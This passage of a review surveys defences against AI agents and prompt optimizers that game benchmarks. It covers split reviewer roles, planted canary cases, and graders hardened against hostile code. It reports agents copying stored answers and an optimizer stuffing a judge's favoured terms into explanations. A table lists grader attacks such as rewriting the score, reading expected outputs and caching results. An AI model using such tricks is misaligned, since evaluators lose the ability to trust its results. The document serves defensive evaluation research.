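### Separate roles and checks that overrule the judge

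VeRO and HarnessOpt-Bench restrict the optimizer, but in each, one agent still diagnoses the failures, writes the edits and chooses among the results. Wahi's PROCTOR system divides this work. One language model, the Critic, diagnoses failed cases but may not suggest wording. A second, the Optimizer, drafts an edit. A third, the Teacher, judges whether the edit is general, clear and workable. None of the three has tools or sees the held-out cases. Only a coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, can read files, run evaluations and apply edits, so no model can approve and apply its own work.

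Before the Teacher sees an edit, the Orchestrator runs four mechanical checks. The edit may add at most one example and normally change at most two instructions. It may not tell the target agent to read files or run commands, and the edited prompt must still load and ask for the same output format. The Orchestrator rejects an edit that fails any of these checks, even if the Teacher would have approved it. If the edit passes and the Teacher approves it, the Orchestrator applies it, reruns the training cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

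Wahi also sets aside about a fifth of the cases at the start and freezes the split. The Orchestrator reads only the total pass rate on these held-out cases, so none of the models learns which ones failed.

Over about fifty iterations on ten suites, the system logged 13 events:

| Reason for the rejection or reversal | Events |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
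| Too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the scoring rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

Wahi counts each event as a corrupted or worse version that the system kept out, but the log supports a weaker claim. The mechanical checks and the Teacher had both accepted the six edits that lowered the pass rate, including one that took a suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tasks caught them, as it would in most optimizers. The two rejections over examples partly reflect an inconsistency, since the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples and the check allowed one. Wahi elsewhere credits a human audit with catching the placeholder. The three blocked instructions to read files or run commands are the clearest successes, because they could have led the agent back to stored answers. The log does not record how many bad edits got through.

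Wahi lists three failures as open, with no mechanical fix, including judges that penalize a stray semicolon more than an illegal contract term and judges that fail sound reasoning because it lacks an expected phrase. The Teacher doesn't solve these problems because it is a language-model judge with the same weaknesses. When it rejects an edit, the Optimizer gets up to three attempts in the same conversation and may just learn what this Teacher accepts.

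To stop the Optimizer from copying cases into the prompt, the Teacher looks for stretches of about ten or more words taken from a training case. This check seems better suited to ordinary code, which could do it exactly, while a model might miss a match. The optimizer in *HarnessEvolve* (2026) also relies on a language model, which rates how likely each edited file is to contain leaked questions and answers. The system rejects files above a threshold. It would make sense to use both methods, since a model can notice a paraphrase that a word match misses.

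### Canary cases

In Wahi's early runs, a faulty test case exposed the agents that had copied stored answers. Its reference answer wrongly flagged a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Wahi now recommends planting such cases, which he calls *canaries*. An agent that doesn't copy answers fails them, so evaluators who see a perfect score search for leaked answers before accepting the result. The method works even when they don't know how the answers leaked.

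Canaries are most effective against an agent that copies everything. If an agent copies the answers to a random tenth of the cases, one canary exposes it 10% of the time and ten canaries expose it 65% of the time. But ten of these impossible cases would make up more than half of a 17-case suite. An agent that recognized a canary could also fail it deliberately, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

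Canaries do not catch prose written to raise a judge's score. Wahi's optimizer added the judge's high-scoring terms to every explanation, but those terms would not make the agent flag a full stop, so the agent would still fail the canary and raise no alarm. A team could catch this by giving the judge a worthless explanation full of the same terms and checking that the judge rejects it.

Canaries could do harm if the optimizer sees them among the failed cases. A canary has a wrong reference answer, and Wahi's optimizer once deleted correct tax rules to match another wrong reference answer. It seems safer to leave canaries out of the failures the optimizer reads.

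### Attacking the grader before release

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that the audit tool BenchJack found at least one major flaw in each of ten widely used benchmarks. Graders therefore need this kind of audit before anyone optimizes against them.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *MULTI-STEP SWE*, describe how they protected the graders of a benchmark published in November. The benchmark has 69 programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. The graders have to run that code, so they assume the code may be hostile.

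The grader runs in a separate container and rebuilds the program from source, ignoring any build the agent left behind. It runs the rebuilt program under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the score, and it stops the agent's remaining processes before calculating the score. If the build fails or too few tests run, the step scores zero, so an agent gains nothing by breaking the grader.

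For tasks that use official test suites with public answers, Zeng and colleagues also grade altered versions. On a task about processing Ethereum transactions, for example, they change account balances and computation limits so that memorized outputs are no longer correct. On tasks about speed, the grader generates new inputs and uses different ones for checking correctness and for timing, so a program cannot store its answers during the correctness check and replay them during timing.

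They also attacked their own graders during development, and added a new check after each attack that worked. Four of the attacks were:

| Task | Attack | Result before the fix | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-sharing server | A background process rewrites the score | Step passed | The score travels through a channel the agent cannot write to |
| Go programming tools | A program reads the expected outputs | 62 of 133 cases passed | Only the administrator account can read them |
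| Protocol Buffers compiler | The official compiler is hidden in a compressed file | Step passed | The scan for copied software includes compressed files |
| BoringSSL encryption library | A program stores outputs for repeated inputs | 194 times faster, against 38 times for the reference solution | Inputs change on every timed call |

Each fix blocks an attack that someone anticipated, and nobody knows how many others remain. Zeng and colleagues also cannot rule out memorization. For one task, they compared the code that agents added with the public library the task came from. In the median step, 9% of the added lines appeared somewhere in that library, and the highest share was 21%. Some matches are ordinary lines that any programmer might write, but the comparison misses copied code with renamed variables.

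### What the safeguards cost

The reviewing models add little to total token use. In one run on Wahi's 100-case suite, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while the evaluations used about 45 million.

Hiding information can make honest work harder. Zhong and colleagues reduced successful cheating to nearly zero by hiding the tests, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests without editing them restored honest performance, but agents could still write special cases for those tests. As a compromise, *HarnessOpt-Bench* shows detailed results only for the development tasks, but there are only 17 of these on Terminal-Bench.

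Outside the 100-case suite, Wahi's held-out sets contain four to eight cases, so a single case moves the score by 12 to 25 points. These sets can reveal a severe failure but are too small to measure an ordinary gain. Suites with fewer than 20 cases, including every compliance suite, have no held-out set.

A hidden test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers can use its scores to decide what to try next without seeing a task. Prasad and colleagues built one task in which the labels are coin flips, so the true accuracy of any method is 50%. Its smallest version has 20 public test labels. Someone who guessed all 20 at random, repeated this 100 times and kept the best attempt would score about 77% on average. A benchmark with a permanent test set has the same problem when many teams publish scores on it, even if each optimizer receives its test score only once. New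 tasks solve this, but they make old scores hard to compare with new ones.

Human review is probably the most expensive safeguard. *Multi-step SWE* has 574 steps, each with its own grader, and engineers with at least five years of experience reviewed every task twice. They checked that the instructions covered everything the graders test and that nobody could pass without doing the work.

### Changing the tasks and the grader between runs

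Ursekar and colleagues call *HarnessOpt-Bench* "hack-resistant, not hackproof". The tasks, tools and grader stay the same in every run, so an optimizer that gets repeated feedback may find strategies that work only in that setup. For future versions, they propose that each run slightly vary the tasks, the tools' behaviour and the way the grader is written.

This proposal has no test results yet. It should expose an agent that depends on a quirk of one search tool or a mistake in one parser, because the agent's score would drop when that detail changed. It would not expose an error that every version of the grader shares, such as a rubric that leaves out something important.

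The changes would also add noise. If two optimizers get different variations, part of the difference between their scores comes from which variations each one got. Giving both optimizers the same variations, and scoring the starting agent on each variation, would remove much of that noise.
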